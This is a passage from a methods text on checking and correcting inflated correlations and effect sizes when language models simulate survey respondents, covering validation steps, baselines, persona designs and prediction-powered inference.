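A pilot of 70 respondents can show that 0.50 is too high without estimating the true value precisely. If the pilot correlation is 0.20, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.42. This interval excludes 0.50 but includes zero, so the researcher can't yet say whether openness matters at all.

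### Step 2: Compare the slope and the residual variance

Fitting the same regression to both samples shows whether the trait affects the synthetic answers too strongly or other factors affect them too little. The first problem appears as a steeper slope in the synthetic sample, and the second as a smaller residual variance. In the example, the synthetic sample has a slope of 0.4, compared with 0.2 among people, and a residual variance of 0.48, compared with 0.96.

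Both regressions must use the same units, such as points on the answer scale or human standard deviations. But many statistics programs can standardise each dataset by its own spread. With a single trait, that makes the slope equal to the correlation, so comparing slopes adds no information beyond comparing correlations.

The researcher can also put both samples into one regression, with a term for the interaction between the trait and the source of the answer. The coefficient on that term is the difference between the trait's slopes in the two samples. Choi and colleagues used these terms to test which traits affected human and synthetic answers differently.

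If the answers are roughly bell-shaped, a pilot of 70 people has about a 98% chance of detecting that the residual variance has halved, but only about a 40% chance of detecting that the slope has doubled. Raising the chance of detecting the doubled slope to 80% takes about 190 people. A non-significant difference between slopes in a small pilot is therefore poor evidence that the simulated slope is right.

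For unordered groups such as religions, the eta-squared index from the matched surveys takes the place of r, and it has the same weakness.

### Step 3: Compare the whole table of correlations

A model can get one correlation right by luck, so the pilot should include several traits and preferences. Ten measures give 45 correlations. The researcher plots the synthetic correlations against the human ones and checks the fit and slope of the line, as in the personality studies.

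A small pilot makes this comparison understate inflation. With 70 people, chance moves each human correlation by about 0.12 in either direction, and because these correlations are on the horizontal axis, the error flattens the fitted line. If the true human correlations have a standard deviation of 0.15 across pairs of measures, the slope falls by about 40%. Synthetic correlations that are 50% too strong would then produce a slope of about 0.9 and seem slightly too weak.

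If a large existing survey includes the same questions, taking the human correlations from it is safer. Another option is to compare the average squared correlation in two samples of equal size. With samples of 70, chance raises both averages by about 0.014.

### Step 4: Compare with predictors that use no language model

A language model should do better than simple baselines that use only the available human data. The right baseline depends on the claim. For claims about predicting individuals, it is a regression or a lookup table, like those that beat the models in the matched surveys. For claims about the overall spread of answers, it is the pooled human distribution. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010 on how promotions affect purchases of instant noodles. The pooled human distribution, which contains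 no information about the promotion, was closer than any model to people's answers on the number of packs bought. For the choice of brand, five of the ten models came closer than the pooled distribution.

For correlations, a suitable opponent is the Gaussian copula, which the Lithuanian workplace study used. It produces artificial respondents in four stages:

1. Record how often people chose each answer to each question.
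2. Convert the answers to each question into bell-shaped scores that keep their order, and calculate the correlations between these scores.
3. Draw random sets of bell-shaped scores with the same correlations.
4. Convert each score back into an answer, so that every option appears about as often as it did among people.

That study, a psychometric audit from August 2026, used 68 questions and 37 models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave each sample a similarity score between 0 and 1. Matching answer distributions count for a quarter of the score, and matching correlations between questions (2,278 in total) count for another quarter. Reliability and the indirect effect of attitudes on performance count for a fifth each, and demographic differences count for a tenth.

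Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also estimated how well real people score, because two human samples never match perfectly either. In one version, they replaced the synthetic sample with 53 employees and used the other 210 as the benchmark. In another, they scored the real answers of the 100 employees whom the models had simulated.

| Sample | Overall score | Distributions | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
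| Real answers of the 100 simulated employees | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Real answers of 53 other employees | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human percentages | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The last row is the two-group problem again on a larger scale, with almost perfect distributions and no correlations worth the name.

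The best model scores nearly as well as a sample of 53 real people, whose score is low mainly because correlations from so few people are noisy. The fairer ceiling is the 0.89 scored by 100 real people, since each model also had 100 respondents. That ceiling is slightly too high, because the 100 people are also among the 263 in the benchmark. The copula's score is raised in the same way, because the benchmark includes the 163 employees it was fitted to. Whether the copula or the best model scores higher also depends on the weights.

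The copula was fitted to 163 completed questionnaires, while the models had only eleven facts about each person. The comparison is therefore unfair for someone with no human data, but a researcher who has followed these steps has some. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend a statistical baseline over a language model for power calculations. A copula fitted to a pilot of 70 is still subject to the pilot's sampling error, so it can't estimate a correlation more precisely than the pilot did.

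A single overall score can hide an inflated effect. The median model's indirect effect was 0.42, compared with 0.16 among people, but this effect determines only a fifth of the score. For a more direct test, the researcher can fit a regression to the synthetic answers and use it to predict the pilot participants' answers. In the audit, a regression fitted to human data explained 28% of the variance in other employees' performance scores. For 20 of the 37 models, including MiniMax M3, a regression fitted to synthetic data predicted those scores less accurately than the average did. Either a wrong overall level or a wrong slope can cause this, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

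### Step 5: Vary the model, the wording and the order of traits

A result from one model and one prompt may be specific to that combination. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales in 252 ways. The versions differed in the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic facts in the persona, and the number of questions per call. Versions that ranked the participants well often reproduced the distribution of answers or the correlation between the scales poorly. Cummins then reran the third study from *Out of One, Many* in 66 ways, and the match between the human and synthetic patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

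A trait-preference study that tests every combination of two models, two wordings and two positions for the trait (first or last in the persona) has eight runs. The researcher should report all eight correlations, because anyone who reports only one can choose the most convenient result.

Repeating one of the eight runs unchanged shows how much of the variation is noise. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (a 2026 study of media use) had Gemini answer a questionnaire as 1,144 personas, first three times in the original order, then with the questions shuffled. Shuffling reduced the average error from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, but its effect on some questions was as large as the average error. In the Lithuanian audit, translating the questionnaire into English moved the average answer to a question by 0.26 points, about five times as much as rerunning it unchanged.

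Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because models that share an error will agree on it. On the audit's scale, pairs of models scored 0.73 against each other on average, and the median model scored 0.71 against people. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of all 37 models, the score against people fell to 0.56, lower than for any single model.

### Step 6: Add a trait and an effect that should be null

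One test for false effects is to change a fact about the persona that shouldn't matter, such as month of birth, and see whether the answers change. If they do, the simulation's other effects deserve less trust. A hobby is a worse choice because it can suggest an income or an age. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) warns that changing one attribute in a prompt can also change attributes the prompt doesn't mention.

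Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran this kind of test with gender, which made no detectable difference among the Lithuanian employees. Changing the gender in the profile moved the models' answers by an average of only 0.06 human standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for changing the managerial role. But a researcher can get a much larger number by dividing the average shift by the variation in shifts between respondents, as a common form of Cohen's d for paired data does. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this effect size was 0.40 even though the answers had moved by only 0.10 human standard deviations, because the model had made nearly the same small adjustment for every respondent.

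The other test keeps the trait and changes the outcome, much like the negative-control outcomes for simulated experiments. The researcher adds a preference that earlier research found to be unrelated to openness and checks whether the synthetic correlation is also near zero. The earlier research needs a large sample. If it found a correlation of zero among about 1,000 people, the true correlation should be within 0.06 of zero, but with only 70 people it could be as far away as 0.23.

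Of the seven indirect effects classed as null in the audit, two appeared in the typical model's data and six in GPT-5.4-mini's. One of the seven had an estimate of 0.09 among people and may be a real effect that the sample of 263 employees was too small to confirm. The clearest false alarm was a path from beliefs about organisational change, through feelings about it, to performance of core tasks. The estimate was 0.05 among people and 0.23 in the pooled synthetic data.

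### When cleaner data counts as a failure

The validation framework that Kutzner and colleagues proposed in September 2026 compares synthetic and human samples on their averages, their spread, their reactions to wording and context, and the relationships between their answers. It sets both lower and upper limits for everything except the averages, so a synthetic sample fails if its structure is either weaker or cleaner than that of human data. The upper limits matter because researchers usually welcome high reliability and clear patterns, and may take an inflated correlation as a sign of quality.

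By this rule, the high reliability that Liu and colleagues treated as a strength of their models is a warning sign. That stricter reading is right for planning a study with human participants. A researcher who wants to know how strongly two traits are really related can instead correct the human correlation for unreliability and use the corrected value as the benchmark. The correction is easier if the pilot repeats the preference question a few weeks later.

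Kutzner and colleagues also want researchers to name the relevant subgroups in advance and to report the ratio of synthetic to human variance for each. They note that a subgroup with only thirty human respondents can't support a strong claim in either direction.

Under the framework, researchers need more evidence for a synthetic sample when more depends on the result. A sample that replaces a human one has to match the structure of human answers and the effects of known experiments. For piloting, it only has to match human averages, spread and reactions to context. That seems too lenient when the researcher plans to calculate a sample size from a simulated correlation, since a sample can pass all three checks with a badly inflated correlation.

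The framework paper contains no new data. It discloses that several of its authors work for Artificial Societies, a company that sells synthetic audiences, and that the company funded the others' time. In a companion paper, *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) turn most of the framework into eleven tests and apply them to nine models, using twenty human data sources. They too count excessive consistency as an error, and they often find it. They set no universal pass mark, because the error a study can tolerate depends on its purpose.

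### With no human data

Several of these checks need only the model. A researcher can reword the prompt, move the trait within it, change the persona's month of birth, and run the same persona repeatedly to see whether its answers vary. If rewording changes the correlation between openness and the preference from 0.15 to 0.60, the simulation fails the check and can't justify any particular sample size.

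Passing all of these checks doesn't validate the model. A model that doubles every slope will do so in each run, so the correlation will look stable. Plausible answers don't show that the effect size is right either, and neither do the model's explanations, which can leave out facts that influenced the answers. Hullman and colleagues point out that even a good match with people in a related study doesn't guarantee a correct estimate in the next one, because the model's errors may depend on the trait in a different way.

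Removing the persona descriptions shows how much they change the model's default answers. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), simulated professionals decided how urgently to review cases in clinical-trial screening. The association between their profession and the priority they chose, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 with persona descriptions and 0.06 without them, so almost all of it came from the descriptions. Checking whether real professionals differ that much would require data from real professionals.

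## How to correct inflated effects

Researchers can correct an inflated effect by changing the simulation so that its answers are more like people's, or by adjusting the estimate with human data. Most proposed remedies change the simulation, but most tests of them cover only averages or percentages.

### Asking for probabilities

Forcing a model to pick one answer can widen a gap between groups. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% for liberal personas and 40% for conservative ones. If it always returns the likelier answer, every liberal persona answers yes and every conservative one answers no, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes one of 100. A researcher can avoid this by asking the model for the probability of each option and drawing one answer per persona at random with those probabilities. Recording each persona's average would also keep the gap at 20 points, but it would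 remove the disagreement within each group and so inflate Cohen's d.

Probability prompts improve the overall percentages. Prolific, an online survey platform, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics, then tried to reproduce their answers with synthetic respondents. Asking each persona for probabilities cut the error in the distributions by 35% to 48%, according to Research Live's trade-press report *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. No method was as accurate as a second human sample. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

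Associations improve less reliably. Chen and colleagues found that group membership still explained too much of the variation when models gave probabilities. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave probabilities for personas from 30 demographic groups. When the model first wrote a short profile of each persona, the average error in the groups' answers fell from 6.1 to 4.5 points, but the differences between groups became less accurate. For the typical answer option, the correlation across groups between synthetic and real shares fell from 0.79 to 0.70.

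Another approach is to ask the model once for the whole population's distribution of answers. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that in 85% of the cases tested, separately simulated respondents were far more concentrated on one option than this direct estimate was. But a direct estimate contains no individual respondents, so researchers can't correlate answers with a trait unless they ask for a separate estimate for each group.

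Researchers can also reshape the simulated answers afterwards. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes a transformation that makes the shape of a distribution more like that of human answers but preserves the average, so two countries' averages that are too far apart stay that way. A wider spread within each country would lower Cohen's d, but the gap in scale points would still be wrong.

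### Mapping free text to a scale

Models often avoid the ends of a rating scale when they have to reply with a number. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, let the model answer in words instead. The model plays a consumer who sees a product concept and writes a sentence or two about whether they would buy it. A second program turns this text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The closer the text is in meaning to a statement, the more probability the matching point on the scale receives.

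The team tested the method on 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 human answers. With GPT-4o, the similarity between synthetic and human distributions rose from 0.26 for direct ratings to 0.88, where 1 means identical. The ranking of products also improved, with the correlation between synthetic and human product averages rising from about 80% to 90% of the highest value that the noise in the human data allows.

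That correlation can't reveal exaggeration, but Maier and colleagues report that the synthetic product averages were "far more spread out" than the human ones, mainly because the models rated unattractive products too low.

One comparison suggests that the persona helps the model rank products but also causes some of the exaggeration. Without any demographic facts in its prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced product averages that varied as little as the human ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its distributions matched the human ones even better (0.91). But it ranked the products much less accurately, reaching 50% of the attainable correlation instead of 92%.

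The paper's authors all work for either PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy, or Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal care products. Both companies stand to gain from cheaper consumer research.

### Life stories and interviews

A longer persona could weaken the influence of any single label. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had base models invent life stories by answering interview questions, while a second model rejected contradictory or irrelevant replies. The stories averaged about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers matched them to the participants in three American surveys about how the parties see each other.

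The table shows one of these surveys, in which partisans rated both parties on traits such as morality and open-mindedness. The figures are for Democrats. The last column is the spread within groups, calculated by dividing the gap by Cohen's d.

| | Gap | Cohen's d | Implied spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral, demographic questions and answers | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
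| Mixtral, long life story | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, summary of a life story | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |

The life stories brought Mixtral closer to people on both measures, though its gap was still too small and its answers varied too much. GPT-4o produced the same gap, but its Cohen's d was well above the human value because simulated partisans on the same side hardly disagreed. GPT-4o worked from expert-style reflections on the story, reasoned before answering and, unlike Mixtral in this test, was post-trained, so the comparison can't show which of these differences removed the variety.

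Prompting a model with life stories can also shrink a gap that is too wide. On a question about how people think the other party sees them, the human gap for Democrats was 1.09. The gap for Mixtral's simulated Democrats was 2.22 with demographic facts and 1.09 with life stories. For Qwen2's simulated Republicans, the gap fell from 4.45 to 2.72, which is still more than twice the human gap of 1.18.

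Interviews with real people add facts that were not invented by a model. In the Prolific study, adding the transcript of each participant's interview recovered about half of the variance that demographic personas had lost. But the distributions were still less accurate than when the model estimated the population's answers without any personas. Research Live gives no results for correlations or group gaps. It quotes the first author, Andrew Gordon, warning against judging methods on a single measure. The method that reproduced the distributions worst was among the best at naming the most popular answer. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) similarly found that prompts that improve the match with individuals can make the distribution worse.

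More personal data helps models tell individuals apart. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built digital twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 further questions. The best twins' answers had a rank correlation of 0.59 with their humans' answers, compared with 0.197 in the mega-study of digital twins. The German survey covers work, family and household equipment, so the answers to many of its questions may be easy to infer from other answers about the same household. At the greatest level of detail, all three models were more accurate when given a person's past answers word for word than when given a written summary. But twins can rank people well and still exaggerate the differences between them.

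### Training on people's answers

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, in this case human answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe models that Kolluri and colleagues trained on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On experiments outside the training data, these models matched the distribution of human answers 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o did.

The results for correlations between answers are less encouraging. In work by Williams and colleagues (2026), cited by Bang and colleagues, neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations found in the World Values Survey. Training did restore most of the human spread in Ahn and colleagues' digital twins. It would therefore lower Cohen's d, but partly by adding the wrong kind of variation.

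Training a model on one kind of survey can also make it less accurate on another. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used models trained on American opinion polls to estimate how many calories people eat in a day. The estimates were off by 181%, compared with 88% when models received only a demographic prompt.

### Why noise is a poor repair

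Missing residual variation inflates a correlation, so a researcher might restore some by raising the model's temperature or adding random numbers to the answers. Noise weakens an exaggerated correlation, as in Liu and colleagues' test, but the earlier worked example shows that it leaves some errors uncorrected.

| | Slope | Residual variance | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
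| Synthetic sample | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Synthetic sample with noise | 0.4 | 3.84 | 0.20 |

Adding noise makes the correlation exactly right, but each step in openness still moves the answer twice as far as it does among people. Matching the correlation despite this steeper slope requires a residual variance four times the human figure. The noise also multiplies every other correlation with that answer by the same factor of 0.4, so a correct correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.12.

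If the slope was right and only the residual was too small, adding the right amount of noise corrects both r and the spread. But it also makes the simulated respondents unreliable, because real people's differences mostly persist, while noise changes with every draw. Bang and colleagues measured this with a survey in which people answered the same political questions twice, ten days apart, and 8.1% of their answers crossed the middle of the scale. With Qwen, the usual remedies, including higher temperature, instructions to avoid stereotypes and added backstories, produced crossings in 15% to 18% of cases.

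### Giving each persona stable disagreements

In November 2026, Bang and colleagues proposed *latent-predisposition personas*, which differ from one another in lasting ways that a demographic profile leaves out. The method has four steps:

1. **Add predispositions.** Each persona starts with age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The researchers then randomly assign a level of political engagement, the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and departures from the usual views of people with similar politics. The quarter of personas who are highly engaged have no departures. Those with medium engagement depart on about half of the issue areas, and those with low engagement on about four in five.
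2. **Read the probabilities.** For each question, the researchers record the probability that the model gives each answer.
3. **Sharpen them.** They raise each probability to the power of 1/0.15 and rescale the results to add up to 1. A split of 60% to 40% becomes 94% to 6%, so the persona nearly always gives the same answer when asked again.
4. **Match known percentages.** They shift probability up or down the scale until the sample matches human percentages for each question, overall or within each party. The shift keeps the personas in the same order.

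One persona is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate change and is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. This persona disagrees with the party on the same issue every time, which weakens the correlation between issues without making the answers erratic.

The table gives Qwen's results on the ten-day survey as multiples of the human values. All four versions match the human percentages within each party.

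| | Correlation between unrelated issues | Consistency when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic persona | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Demographic persona, higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Demographic persona, sharpened | 1.66 | 0.94 |
| Latent-predisposition persona | 1.10 | 0.95 |

The demographic persona looks acceptable at 1.21 only because its answers are so inconsistent. The excess correlation returns once sharpening makes them consistent. The new personas come close to people on both measures. Among methods with similar consistency, they had the smallest error in the table of correlations in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. That error was still larger than the difference between two human samples.

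Most of the improvement comes from the stable disagreements. When Bang and colleagues replaced the new details with hobbies and daily routines in the same format, the error with Qwen rose from 1.68 to 2.10, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement. Adding the same predispositions directly to the demographic personas' probabilities, without mentioning them in the prompt, worked nearly as well for Qwen but barely helped for Gemma.

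The method has so far worked on three American political surveys, where party dominates. The researcher must name every issue area in advance, because a disagreement about climate doesn't carry over to an unnamed topic. Results were mixed for GPT-6.1-Sol, which gave no probabilities to sharpen. When party percentages were available, simply telling the model that people hold mixed views worked better.

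Step 4 also limits what the method can correct. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is accurate because the researchers supply human percentages for each party. Nobody publishes such tables for people with high and low openness, so a study of openness and travel could not be corrected this way. Treatment effects also stayed too large. News frames that moved people's opinions by 0.10 standard deviations moved those of Qwen's demographic personas by 0.64 and those of the new personas by 0.39 to 0.48.

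### Correcting the estimate with human answers

With *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, the simulation can stay biased. The researcher needs a large set of profiles from the population, such as census records, and a random sample of people from the same population who answer the real question. The model answers for everyone, including the people in the sample. Their answers show how wrong the model is on average, and the researcher adds that error back:

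> corrected average = synthetic average over all profiles + average of (human answer − synthetic answer) in the human sample

Suppose a model answers the question about the free week for 10,000 profiles, and 200 people also answer it, 100 with low openness and 100 with high. All the numbers are invented.

| Average answer | Low openness | High openness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 10,000 profiles | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
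| Model, the 200 participants | 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| The 200 participants themselves | 3.5 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Human minus model | +0.9 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Corrected average | 3.4 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

The method corrects the model's gap of 3.0 to 1.3. Of this, 1.1 comes from the people's own answers and 0.2 from the difference between the model's two gaps. Judging by the model's answers, the two groups of participants seem to happen to be slightly more alike than the same groups in the population, so the method adjusts for this. If the model exaggerated twice as much, both of its gaps would grow and the exaggeration would still cancel.

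Here the method took the extra 0.2 at face value, which is unwise when the model is known to exaggerate. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1:

> corrected estimate = human estimate + weight × (model's estimate for all profiles − model's estimate for the human sample)

With a weight of 0.3, the corrected gap is 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.16. A weight of 0 leaves the model out. The researcher calculates the weight from the data to make the result as precise as possible.

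The same formula works for a regression slope. If the slope for openness is 0.19 in the human answers, 0.38 in the model's answers for the same people and 0.40 in its answers for all profiles, the corrected slope is 0.19 + 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.38) = 0.196. Hullman and colleagues showed that the bias comes from a link between the model's errors and the trait, and PPI uses the human sample to measure and remove that link. To turn the corrected slope into a correlation, the researcher should divide by the spread of the human answers, because the synthetic spread may be too small.

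*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the method requires. The people who answer must be a random subset of the population that the profiles describe, and every profile must be complete. If only keen travellers volunteer, the model's errors in predicting their answers are a poor guide to its errors for other people. The model must also not have learned from the answers used to correct it, because its errors would then look too small. A pilot survey of people can supply those answers if the researcher hasn't used it to choose the prompt.

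### What the correction gains

PPI removes the bias, but the human sample alone would have given an unbiased estimate too. The model's contribution is extra precision. For an average, with the best weight and unlimited synthetic answers, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the gain as an effective sample size, the number of people who would provide the same precision without a model:

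> effective sample size = people surveyed / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between people's answers and the model's answers for the same people. In the European survey it was 0.28 for Gemini, so 1,000 people would give an effective sample size of 1,000 / (1 − 0.078), or about 1,085.

| Source of the predictions | r | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twins in the mega-study | 0.197 | 1,040 |
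| Gemini, European survey | 0.28 | 1,085 |
| Ridge regression, European survey | 0.44 | 1,240 |
| GPT-5-mini, Americans' self-rated health | 0.44 | 1,240 |

Doubling the effective sample would take a correlation of about 0.71. Wei and Zhu's figure for self-rated health shows that a language model can be useful when the profile predicts the answer well. Ordinary supervised learning needed about 1,000 training answers to do as well on that question, so a language model has an advantage when nobody has collected answers to a question yet.

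Across 83 questions from two American surveys, Wei and Zhu found that the best language models increased the effective sample by only 2.6% to 2.8% on average when estimating means. Statistical models trained on people's answers added 7% to 12%. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues describe, 100,000 synthetic decisions raised the effective sample from 10,000 people to at most 11,275. Sociologists call combining human and synthetic answers a *mixed subjects design*, and those who proposed it provide a way to calculate the cheapest mix for a given precision.

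The gains for regression slopes were usually smaller than those for averages. With the two openness groups, for example, the model's link between openness and the answer cancels out of the corrected gap, so it can't add precision. The model helps only if it can predict who answers higher *within* each group, and a model that relies too much on the trait may do this poorly. Even with a correlation of 0.28 within the groups and a spread of 2 points, the 95% interval around the gap would only shrink from about ±0.55 to ±0.53.

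A badly chosen weight can make the estimate less precise than using no model at all. If a researcher gave Gemini's answers in the European survey full weight, a sample of 1,000 people would be only as informative as about 740 people without the model, because the model's errors would add more variation than its predictions remove. The best weight in this case is about 0.3.

Krsteski and colleagues observed the same loss on three survey questions, with 100 human answers to each. Without correction, the average error ranged from 35% to 86%, depending on how they prompted or trained the models. At full weight, the correction lowered the error but reduced the effective sample by about a third or more. With the best weight, the error fell to 3–5%, and the effective sample grew by 1% to 7% on average. They advise researchers with few human answers to use most of them for the correction rather than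 for fine-tuning.

Very small human samples leave too little data to choose the weight. Song and colleagues cite a result showing that, for bell-shaped data, PPI++ beats the human answers alone only if r exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people. The threshold is about 0.10 with 100 people and almost 0.28 with 15.

Researchers can collect more human answers to the questions where the model is least useful. To identify these questions, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using earlier surveys, answered by both people and models, to predict how much variation the correction will leave on each new question.

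### Dividing by an inflation factor

Hewitt and colleagues' simulated treatment effects were about twice the real size, but halving every synthetic effect can replace a new human sample only if every effect is inflated by the same factor. In the table, three synthetic correlations are all 0.40 and the corresponding human correlations differ, so halving cannot correct all three.

| Human r | Inflation | Synthetic r | After halving | People planned | People needed |
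|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 194 | 194 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 194 | 782 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 194 | 47 |

The study in the middle row would have about a 28% chance of detecting its effect, and the one in the last row would recruit four times as many people as it needs. Researchers can't tell from the synthetic data which of the three cases they are in.

Real inflation varies at least this much. It ranged from 1.6 to 4.6 times for unrelated political issues in Bang and colleagues' tests, and from 1.5 to 2.3 times for believing and sharing false claims in Choi and colleagues' surveys. Division also can't reduce the estimate for an invented link to zero or correct an estimate with the wrong sign.

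A correction factor is easiest to defend when comparisons with human data show a steady ratio between simulated and human effects on very similar measures. Liu and colleagues' personality questionnaires nearly meet this condition, because a single line with a slope of 1.42 fitted Gemini's correlations well. The factor would still apply only to that model, that kind of persona and similar questionnaires.

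Hullman and colleagues describe a more flexible alternative. The researcher uses human answers to estimate how the model's error varies with the profile, then subtracts the predicted error from each synthetic answer. This can correct errors that differ between kinds of people, and even effects with the wrong sign. But if the researcher leaves a trait out of the error model, or has too few human respondents to estimate its influence, the bias for that trait remains. PPI doesn't depend on the researcher choosing the right form for the error.

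### Reporting an effect without a correction

A researcher with no human answers can still report what the model did. For example, they can report that openness correlated at 0.50 with a preference for new places in GPT-5-mini's answers, which suggests the hypothesis that open people prefer new places. Hullman and colleagues consider this kind of exploratory use reasonable.

They also warn that a simulated ranking is less precise than it looks. Many effects in social science are small, with correlations of roughly 0.10 to 0.35, and even a slight bias can hide or reverse them. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes were among the smaller effects. Reporting that a few ideas did well is therefore safer than naming a winner.

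The researcher should report the slope or gap in scale points and the spread within groups, as well as Cohen's d. Readers also need the range of results across models and prompts, the exact model version, and how consistently each persona answers when asked again. It is best to leave out p-values from thousands of synthetic respondents.

Researchers can base the size of a later human study on the smallest correlation that would matter in practice, rather than on the simulated effect. If that correlation is 0.15, the study needs about 346 people. Publishing the simulated and human effects together, including for ideas that failed, would show other researchers how inaccurate such simulations are.
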